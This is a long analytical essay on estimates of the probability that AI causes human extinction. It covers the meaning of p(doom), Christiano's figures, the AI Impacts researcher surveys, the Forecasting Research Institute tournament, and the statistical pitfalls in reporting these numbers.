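# Expert estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, and the paperclip-maximiser thought experiment

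## What does a probability of AI-caused extinction measure?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads and experienced forecasters have given figures from close to zero to close to 100%. Some gave their figures in surveys or forecasting tournaments, some multiplied together the probabilities of a chain of events, and quite a few gave an interviewer an intuitive estimate.

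A probability such as 10% doesn't explain how AI would cause human extinction, so estimates are usually accompanied by a story. The best-known, which often appears alongside them, is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wipes out humanity without malice, because people are in its way and the things they live on are raw material. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) moves from p(doom) to the paperclip maximiser within a few lines and dismisses the scenario as science fiction. Nobody can tell whether the estimates could be justified without the scenario until it is settled what they measure.

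### A number for an expectation

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects AI to end humanity. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the yearly chance of a house fire, because there are no cases of AI ending humanity to count. The online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of comparable cases. Nor does it mean a 20% chance that catastrophe is already inevitable, although the word "doom" can suggest that.

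Researchers in philosophy and cognitive science commonly model opinions as subjective probabilities, and learning as the updating of those probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* presents the "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money, as one of the ways to show that reasonable beliefs follow the laws of probability. Suppose a man gives 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. He would then consider 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever the weather does.

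But the laws of probability only require one person's estimates to be consistent with each other. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and survival at 99% meets that requirement, and so does someone who puts them at 90% and 10%. No bookmaker could offer either of them a set of bets that they would consider fair but that would guarantee them a loss.

We can compare the judgement of two coherent people by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% probability, about one in ten should happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none for human extinction, so we can only check a person's record on other questions.

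When many people estimate a probability, the mean and median of their answers can differ widely. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%, while the median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. Four of the five answers are below the mean because the 82% accounts for most of the total. Answers on this subject are scattered enough that a headline writer can choose between a frightening average and a mild one without misreporting anything.

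### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the long-term risks of AI. He wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suspected that people were seeking attention. He observed that people who announce the end of the world often have plans to save it, and that predictions of doom sell. He was writing about such predictions in general rather than AI in particular. His examples were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for decades, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put a probability of 0.5 in a book about the century's dangers.

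The term then more or less disappears. A forum reader who later searched for it found another Tyler comment from 2010 and nothing further until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion. That was one person's search, and people may well have been using the term in private. It came into wide use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, began to warn publicly of the risks. In July, Eisikovits wrote that executives and safety researchers had spent months offering such predictions. In December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as a morbid question going round the technology industry, and defined the term as a way to *signal* an opinion.

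Some people who took the risk seriously were already complaining about how p(doom) was understood. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) argued that the number had become a way to signal membership of one subculture and an easy joke for everyone outside it, and that anyone worried about AI should drop it. People kept using it, and in September 2026, after Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about extinction, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained the term to general readers as shorthand for a "best guess".

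A companion article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reports that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. An engineer with a detailed model of a failing part and a researcher who barely knows what to think can both arrive at 10%, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much evidence is behind it.

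### Which doom?

King's first objection, which I think has held up best, was that people use p(doom) for a dozen different quantities. One difference is which event they mean. Some mean extinction, the death of every human. Others include permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control over its future, and others loosely mean things going really badly. According to King, many people even use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

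People who expect similar outcomes can seem to disagree because they define doom differently. A reader replying to King imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who both think disempowerment very likely, though neither much expects AI to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and reports 90%. Bob counts only extinction and reports 5%. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, but he expects it to lose control and accepts that as a consequence of progress. People can also report the same figure while imagining different outcomes. Nathan Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes two such people, one thinking of AI killing humans to use their atoms and the other of a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well. Those two would probably favour different responses.

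There is no settled usage. Writers on existential risk generally count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. But a member of the effective altruism movement, where much of this writing originates, polled fellow members on the mildest outcome they would still call doom, and about four in five of the 21 who answered left disempowerment out. The group was tiny and self-selected, but its members knew the vocabulary.

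The probability depends heavily on the outcome in question. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, showed this in a short post in April 2023 that gave separate probabilities for several outcomes. He defined "AI takeover" as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, which could happen without anyone dying. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

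| Outcome | Christiano's guess | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

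The rows overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some futures two or three times. They also allow a first use of conditional probability, the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. Mass death through takeover has 11% and takeover has 22%, so given a takeover, Christiano thought it roughly an even bet that most people die. (Only roughly, because the 11% seems to cover deaths within ten years, and a few might come later.)

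None of the three totals is strictly a probability of extinction. Killing more than half of humanity could still leave billions alive. Christiano treated that outcome and extinction as close when he added up the last row, and admitted in the discussion underneath that he had been imprecise.

Within days, the press was reporting figures from Christiano's post separately. On 3 May 2023, Bove reported a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die (*OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). Another headline the same day gave Christiano a 50% chance of "doom", and at least one widely read list of p(doom) figures still shows 50% beside his name. Both numbers fit the post, but they belong to different rows.

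He had asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise. He described them as best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and wrote that he might answer the same question with 50%, 66% or 33% on different days without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his day job.

### By when, and given what?

A probability also needs a deadline, and here the arithmetic is less forgiving than it looks. Suppose the risk is 10% in every decade for as long as anybody is left to face it. Humanity survives one decade with probability 0.9, and ten decades in a row with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.35. The risk over the century is therefore

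$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

or 65%. Now go the other way. If the risk is 10% over a whole century and spread evenly, the chance of surviving each decade is the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.99, and the risk per decade comes to

$$1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. Two speakers can both say "ten per cent", one with the next decade in mind and the other the next hundred years, and differ nearly tenfold about the danger to people alive now.

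The even spread is an assumption, and perhaps a poor one. Christiano thought that almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of building powerful AI. If all the danger falls within one decade of this century, a 10% risk for that decade is also a 10% risk for the century. So to convert an estimate from one deadline to another, you need to know when the speaker expects the danger to arrive and whether they expect it to pass. Christiano's ten-year period starts when powerful AI is built, so turning his 20% into a figure for 2050 would require a separate forecast of when that will happen.

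Some people set no deadline. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Any constant risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough period. Anyone who gives a modest figure for "ever" is therefore fairly hopeful that the risk will eventually fall away.

Then there is the matter of what the speaker is assuming. King's list separates the chance that we die from the chance that we die *given* artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do), and both from the chance that we die given superintelligence. Writing S for "someone builds superintelligence before the deadline" and reading the upright bar as "given", the parts combine like this:

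$$P(\text{doom}) = P(S)\,P(\text{doom} \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 25% chance of causing human extinction if it does, and that AI poses no extinction risk otherwise. She could truthfully give a journalist either 25%, her estimate conditional on superintelligence arriving, or 10% (0.4 × 0.25), her unconditional estimate.

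Two people can also give the same probability of extinction while holding opposite beliefs. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving and would certainly kill everyone, while the other thinks it is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both report 10%, but the first could change his mind on learning whether today's language models can lead to AGI, and the second on learning how hard it is to give a superintelligence the aims its builders intend.

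### With or without a fight

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe may or may not account for the efforts people will presumably make to prevent it. Christiano confirmed that his were all-things-considered estimates, which included the fact that "we will do our best". His post put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at 15%. When asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, he put it at about 50%. On those numbers, expected countermeasures remove more than two thirds of the risk, and quoting the 50% as a forecast leaves them out.

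In the exchange that drew this out of him, Christiano and a reader, though both careful, were at first answering different questions. The reader had offered a conditional figure of more than 95%, and Christiano responded with his 50%. The reader then explained that the 95% rested on a different assumption, that people do try but whatever they try turns out to be *insufficient*. That assumption is much grimmer than it sounds. If the precautions are already known to be inadequate, only luck can avert the danger, so a very high figure follows almost from the wording.

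The 95% view is also compatible with a fairly moderate forecast. Suppose somebody who holds it sees a one-in-five chance that the precautions prove insufficient, and a negligible risk otherwise. Multiplying gives 19%, slightly below Christiano's 22% for takeover. The real disagreement between the two was considerable, and concerned how hard the technical problem is and how much governments and companies would have to do about it. Christiano doubted that "no effort" described a coherent alternative, since firms take some precautions just to sell a working product, and he called the vagueness of the condition "a pretty serious ambiguity".

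## What have surveys of AI researchers asked, and what did they find?

Survey respondents can't write back and forth to clarify what a question means, as Christiano and his reader could, so their answers depend heavily on its wording. The most quoted surveys on this subject come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept nearly all its questions the same.

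AI Impacts selects experts for its surveys by where they have published, not by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. From 2023 it also included researchers who had published at three more conferences or in a journal. A paper at one of these venues is good evidence that someone can do AI research, but not that they have ever thought about whether AI could cause human extinction.

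In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then had to split 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80% because each median was taken separately, so the five figures together are not any one respondent's forecast.

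The 5% is also a conditional probability, since respondents had to assume that the machines exist. Someone who doubted that anyone would ever build them could still have answered 50%.

"Extremely bad" leaves a good deal to the imagination, and in 2022 AI Impacts added questions that name the outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics of the surveys, lists three versions:

- The general wording asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
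- The control wording has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, in place of "future AI advances".
- The 100-year wording, new in 2023, is the general wording with a deadline, "within the next 100 years".

| Survey | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – |
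| 2022 | About 4,300 authors from two conferences | 738 | 17% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – |
| | | | | General wording | 5% | – |
| | | | | Control wording | 10% | – |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – |
| | | | | General wording | 5% | 16.2% |
| | | | | Control wording | 10% | 19.4% |
| | | | | 100-year wording | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | 19,874 email addresses of authors from six venues | 1,580 | 10% | General wording | 10% | 18.3% |
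| | | | | All three wordings together | 10% | 18.2% |

The 2024 survey is the current one, although researchers answered it in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Most of the 2024 figures in the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The 10% response rate is based on all 2,052 people who replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On its website, AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, which can't be right because its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

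### Three ways to ask about extinction

Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw one of three wordings, chosen at random. About half saw the general wording, a quarter the control wording and a quarter the 100-year wording. Because the groups were random, they should have held a similar mix of opinions, so any sizeable difference between their answers should come from the wording.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean estimate of 16.2% for the general wording and 14.4% for the 100-year wording. The general figure should be higher, because it covers catastrophes after the next century as well as those within it. If the two groups held the same opinions, respondents on average placed almost nine tenths of the risk within the next hundred years (14.4 divided by 16.2 is 0.89).

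Researchers given the control wording put the median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI systems at 10%, while those given the general wording put the median for extinction through AI advances of any kind at 5%. The mean was also about three points higher with the control wording. These answers are inconsistent as a group, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also use AI to make a weapon that kills everybody, for example. No individual contradicted himself, because nobody saw both versions. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture, so people who read the general wording didn't think of everything it covers.

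Grace considers this kind of inconsistency a limitation of the experts and lists it first among the surveys' weaknesses. Answers on other subjects are even more inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. It's hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet be unable to take over some occupations for another 56 years. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way the questions were asked probably explain some of it.

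AI Impacts draws a fairly modest conclusion from the answers to the three wordings. If half of one group put the risk at 5% or more within a century, and half of another put it at 5% or more for one particular cause, researchers as a whole presumably put the total risk, from any cause and at any time, at 5% or more, though how much more varies with the wording.

### Why the mean is three times the median

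In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the generally worded question was 5% and the mean was 16%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Since that range leaves out the top twentieth of answers, about 66 people must have answered 70% or higher. Together they add at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean (0.05 × 70), more than a fifth of the total. If all 66 had answered 5% instead, the mean would drop to about 13% or lower, and the median wouldn't change.

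The lower half of the respondents contributes very little. Nobody in it answered more than 5%, so together they add at most 2.5 points to the mean. The rest has to come from the upper half, whose average answer must therefore be at least

$$\frac{16.2 - 0.5 \times 5}{0.5} = 27.4$$

per cent. So half the researchers put the risk at 5% or below, while the other half averaged 27% or more. Hardly anyone need have held a view close to 16%.

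The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while the mean suits someone who considers every respondent, including the 66, equally likely to be right. Readers need to know which one a headline uses, and the press hasn't always got it right. IFLScience called the 5% median the "mean prediction", though the actual mean was more than three times as high. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment. It also referred to AI that becomes "uncontrollable", which is closer to the control wording, for which the median was 10%.

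### Did the estimate double in a year?

The median answer to the general wording rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The two results are largely comparable because AI Impacts asked the same question and invited authors from the same six venues both times. However, the 2024 survey invited authors from a later year, and a smaller share replied.

The doubling is weaker evidence of a change of opinion than it seems, because people answer in round numbers. Many respondents write 5% or 10%, and very few write 7%. A median of 5% will therefore stay there while opinion shifts, then jump to 10% once half of the answers are 10% or higher. The 2024 survey was just past that point. Across the three wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio, and SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, gives the median for the same 1,489 answers as 10%. If 2% of respondents had written 5% instead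 of 10%, the median would have stayed at 5%.

In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. For the general wording, the share must have been below half, or the median would have been at least 10%. So a difference in the answers of fewer than one in ten respondents was probably enough to double the median.

The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3% for the general wording. To compare the pooled figure, the three means from 2023 can be weighted by the share of people who saw each wording:

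$$0.5 \times 16.2 + 0.25 \times 19.4 + 0.25 \times 14.4 \approx 16.6$$

The 2024 equivalent was 18.2%, a rise of less than two points.

Chance could account for some of that. Kauk gives the standard deviation of the 2023 answers, a measure of their spread, as 23 percentage points. Dividing it by the square root of the number of answers gives the typical error in the mean, about 0.6 points for 1,321 people. If roughly half of the 1,489 people in 2024 also saw the general wording, and their answers were as spread out, the typical error is about 0.8 points for that year and about 1 point for the difference between the two years. The observed rise of 2.1 points is about twice that, just enough to take seriously, but it is smaller than the 3.2-point difference between the general and control wordings in 2023. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried between the two surveys, though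 far less than twice as worried.

Researchers' answers differ from one another far more than they have changed over time. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that these figures show the field can't agree on anything. That's a little too strong if it means the answers carry no information, since half of the respondents answered 10% or more and so thought the danger far from negligible. But the disagreement is a fair reason not to quote the median of 10% as the view of "the experts".

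### Who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and about 90% did not in 2024. If those who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. A reader raised this possibility when AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, and suggested that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey.

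Another reader of the AI Impacts announcement replied with a calculation. Suppose 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and such people were three times as likely as everyone else to respond. Correcting for this means dividing the 40 by three and keeping the other 60, which gives about 13 worried researchers for every 60 unworried ones. About 18% of the field would then still put the risk at 10% or more.

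This is a good defence of the claim that many researchers are worried, but not of the median estimate. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If they were three times as likely to reply as researchers with lower estimates, the same correction would reduce their share to a quarter, and the median for the whole field would be below 5%.

Grace defends the median with other evidence. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and sent repeated reminders, which should both attract people with no particular interest in the topic. Human extinction came up only on the third page, and only about 15% of those who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any.

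She also checked the answers of people who couldn't have had much of an agenda. Respondents had said how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% picked the top option, "a great deal", which sets a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. The median among those who picked "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the overall median can't be explained by a group of people already committed to worrying about AI.

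That seems right, but it only deals with one kind of bias. A researcher who deletes the email because they find speculation about the future of AI silly isn't counted among those who answered despite having thought "very little" about it. Grace accepts that a few researchers refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take part, and 12 of the many thousands who didn't take part used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down, but 12 replies are too few to show how common that motive is.

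The differences she could measure were modest. In 2023 women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so the figure would have been higher if more of them had replied.

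Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, the AI Impacts surveys' response rates are ordinary or slightly better. A low response rate is still a problem even if it is normal, and Grace lists non-response among the limitations she can't rule out. One remedy she suggests is to pay a few people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ.

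Only about a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered the 100-year extinction question, because AI Impacts showed it to only about a quarter of them. A related complaint, that most respondents skipped the extinction questions, is therefore mistaken. On average, 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it. Grace also works through a worst case, in which the 5% of respondents who dropped out before the end were the least worried 5%, and the 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of those who remained. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which, like the reported median, was 5%.

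### The organisers and their questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The article also objected to the framing of the questions, arguing that repeatedly bringing up extinction encourages people to take it seriously and draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

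Grace has some evidence about whether the organisers' affiliations affected the results. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. Response rates were similar for all the logos, at about 8 to 9% before most of the reminders. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. She also compared groups that should be more likely to recognise the organisers, such as people who had studied in the United States, with groups that should be less likely to. The median estimate in every group was at least 5%.

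She responds to the suggestion that she might want to please her funders by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She adds that much of it is paid to respondents solely to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results on purpose.

The complaint about framing is harder to answer. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction, so it didn't lead everyone straight to the worst case. But a survey can't ask how probable people think extinction is without mentioning it, and some may then give a few per cent to a possibility they would never have raised themselves.

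Other results suggest that the typical AI researcher does not live in fear of extinction. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio rightly adds that none of this refutes the 10% estimate. People can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening and still spend their days worrying about something more immediate.

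### What did they mean by 5%?

Survey answers may be unreliable when respondents rarely deal in probabilities. Critics have suggested that people write 5% when they mean something tiny, perhaps one in a million, and a group of respondents in another study did give far lower figures when asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many others entered 10% or 50%, and nobody supposes that they meant something tiny.

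Her reply works well against the idea that people write 5% when they mean one in a million, but less well against the milder suspicion that they write it to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" and would be just as happy with 2% or 8%. She more or less grants this when she says that readers should treat the answers as rough estimates. Still, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who hadn't. This suggests that the figures aren't merely careless, since you would expect careless overestimates to shrink with reflection.

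Grace concedes another weakness, which matters more for anyone who wants to know about extinction. All three wordings combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. She chose the broader event to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people are still alive. The two estimates therefore can't be separated, and a researcher who answers 10% may expect a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse.

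There are hints that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of these estimates. Some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes, and in Grace's experience AI researchers tend to worry more about those. If she is right, the claim that "AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction" exaggerates their answers, perhaps by a lot. AI Impacts also didn't ask for the reasoning behind each probability, which Severin Field has since surveyed separately.

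Grace defends the surveys as a response to people who used to say that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and has never claimed that they produce reliable forecasts. Thousands of researchers, most of them with no connection to AI safety, gave answers well above zero. For Grace's purpose, it hardly matters whether the true median is 3%, 5% or 10%, or exactly how respondents divided it between extinction and disempowerment.

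### Different people, different numbers

Estimates are several times higher among people who work on AI safety. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Both questions cover more than extinction or disempowerment, so the wording may explain part of the gap between these answers and the 5% that AI Impacts found.

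In a February 2026 poll, taken before a summit on existential risk, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. AI researchers who were asked in 2023 about the next 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, even though their question covered about 25 more years.

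Some of that difference may reflect knowledge, since the 59 have presumably spent far longer on the question than someone who designs image classifiers and may have seen dangers that others have missed. They also expect powerful AI fairly soon. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence is 2033, which leaves most of the century for something to go wrong. But people who think AI is likely to be catastrophic have a much stronger reason to go into AI safety than people who think the risk is negligible, so high estimates would be typical of the field even if nobody had learned anything there. The poll can't show how much each explanation contributes, and the 59 include only attendees who let the organisers publish their answers.

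Among AI Impacts' respondents, the estimates of people who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher, but far less than five times higher. This is weak evidence that choice of career explains much of the gap, although having thought "a lot" about the subject isn't the same as working on it every day.

Event audiences are even more self-selected than survey respondents. At a Harvard event in 2026, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, far above the median of the 59 safety specialists. This shows how easily a poll of people who chose to attend can produce a figure of around 50%. It is not evidence that the audience knew more about the danger than people who study it for a living.

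Kauk put the general wording to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the median for AI researchers in 2024, but the spread was far narrower. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. The models mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the explanations they gave with their answers, and Kauk considers it unlikely that they reached an independent judgement. Their training data probably included published polls, including those by AI Impacts. A chatbot asked for its p(doom) may therefore give an average of what people have already said, without showing how much they disagree.

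## Why do practised forecasters give lower figures?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament in which participants spent most of their effort defending their figures. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys never had to do this. The tournament's 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other possible causes of catastrophe, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate answers in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters earned that record mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within a couple of years.

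The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. Participants made their first forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides argued before everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

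FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. A few thousand survivors would not quite be the death of every human being, but the definition does at least leave out disempowerment, which AI Impacts had included. FRI's account of the AI forecasts gives these medians for events that AI causes:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
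|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by then was about eight times as high. Individual answers varied much more. Among superforecasters who answered above zero, the highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

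The superforecasters still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

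### Five per cent, or one in 30 million

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. It's unclear whether anyone can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a thousand, and a companion experiment with members of the public suggests that most people can't.

FRI asked one group of people for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity will go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Their median answer was 5%. FRI showed a second group examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer the same question in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower.

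Readers who discussed FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) set out most of the dispute over what the experiment implies for the experts. One reader saw a strong case of anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards whatever numbers the question brings to mind. People mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, and see odds when they read about lotteries. This reader wondered whether the AI experts' median of 2% would have been 1 in 50,000 if someone had asked them for odds.

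An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect probably mattered less in the tournament because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that the effect was six orders of magnitude, so it could be a hundred times smaller for experts and still divide their estimates by 10,000.

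Another reader suspected that the examples, rather than the odds format, had lowered the estimates. Someone who has just read about the chance of being killed by lightning may well give a tiny answer in any format. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reader proposed a follow-up that would pair examples of rare events with percentages and examples of common events with odds.

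The tournament answers give some support to the FRI employee. Superforecasters who typed 0.0001% for 2030, and experts who typed 0.02%, plainly didn't feel confined to numbers between 1 and 99. But the experts' 3% for 2100, like the 5% in AI Impacts' surveys, could still just be a loose way to write "unlikely". I don't think either of the public's answers, 5% or 1 in 30 million, can be called its opinion, because most people probably had no figure in mind until FRI asked for one.

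### Why so few minds changed

FRI offered participants cash prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions about events after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring", because the outcomes would be known too late to determine payment. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were. Despite these incentives, four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

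Several participants blamed the format. They wrote to a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and one said he often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another kept wishing for a call to dig into people's assumptions. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain the danger had left. One participant thought strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

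The two sides also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably heard the main objections before, and the superforecasters may have seen many alarming predictions fail.

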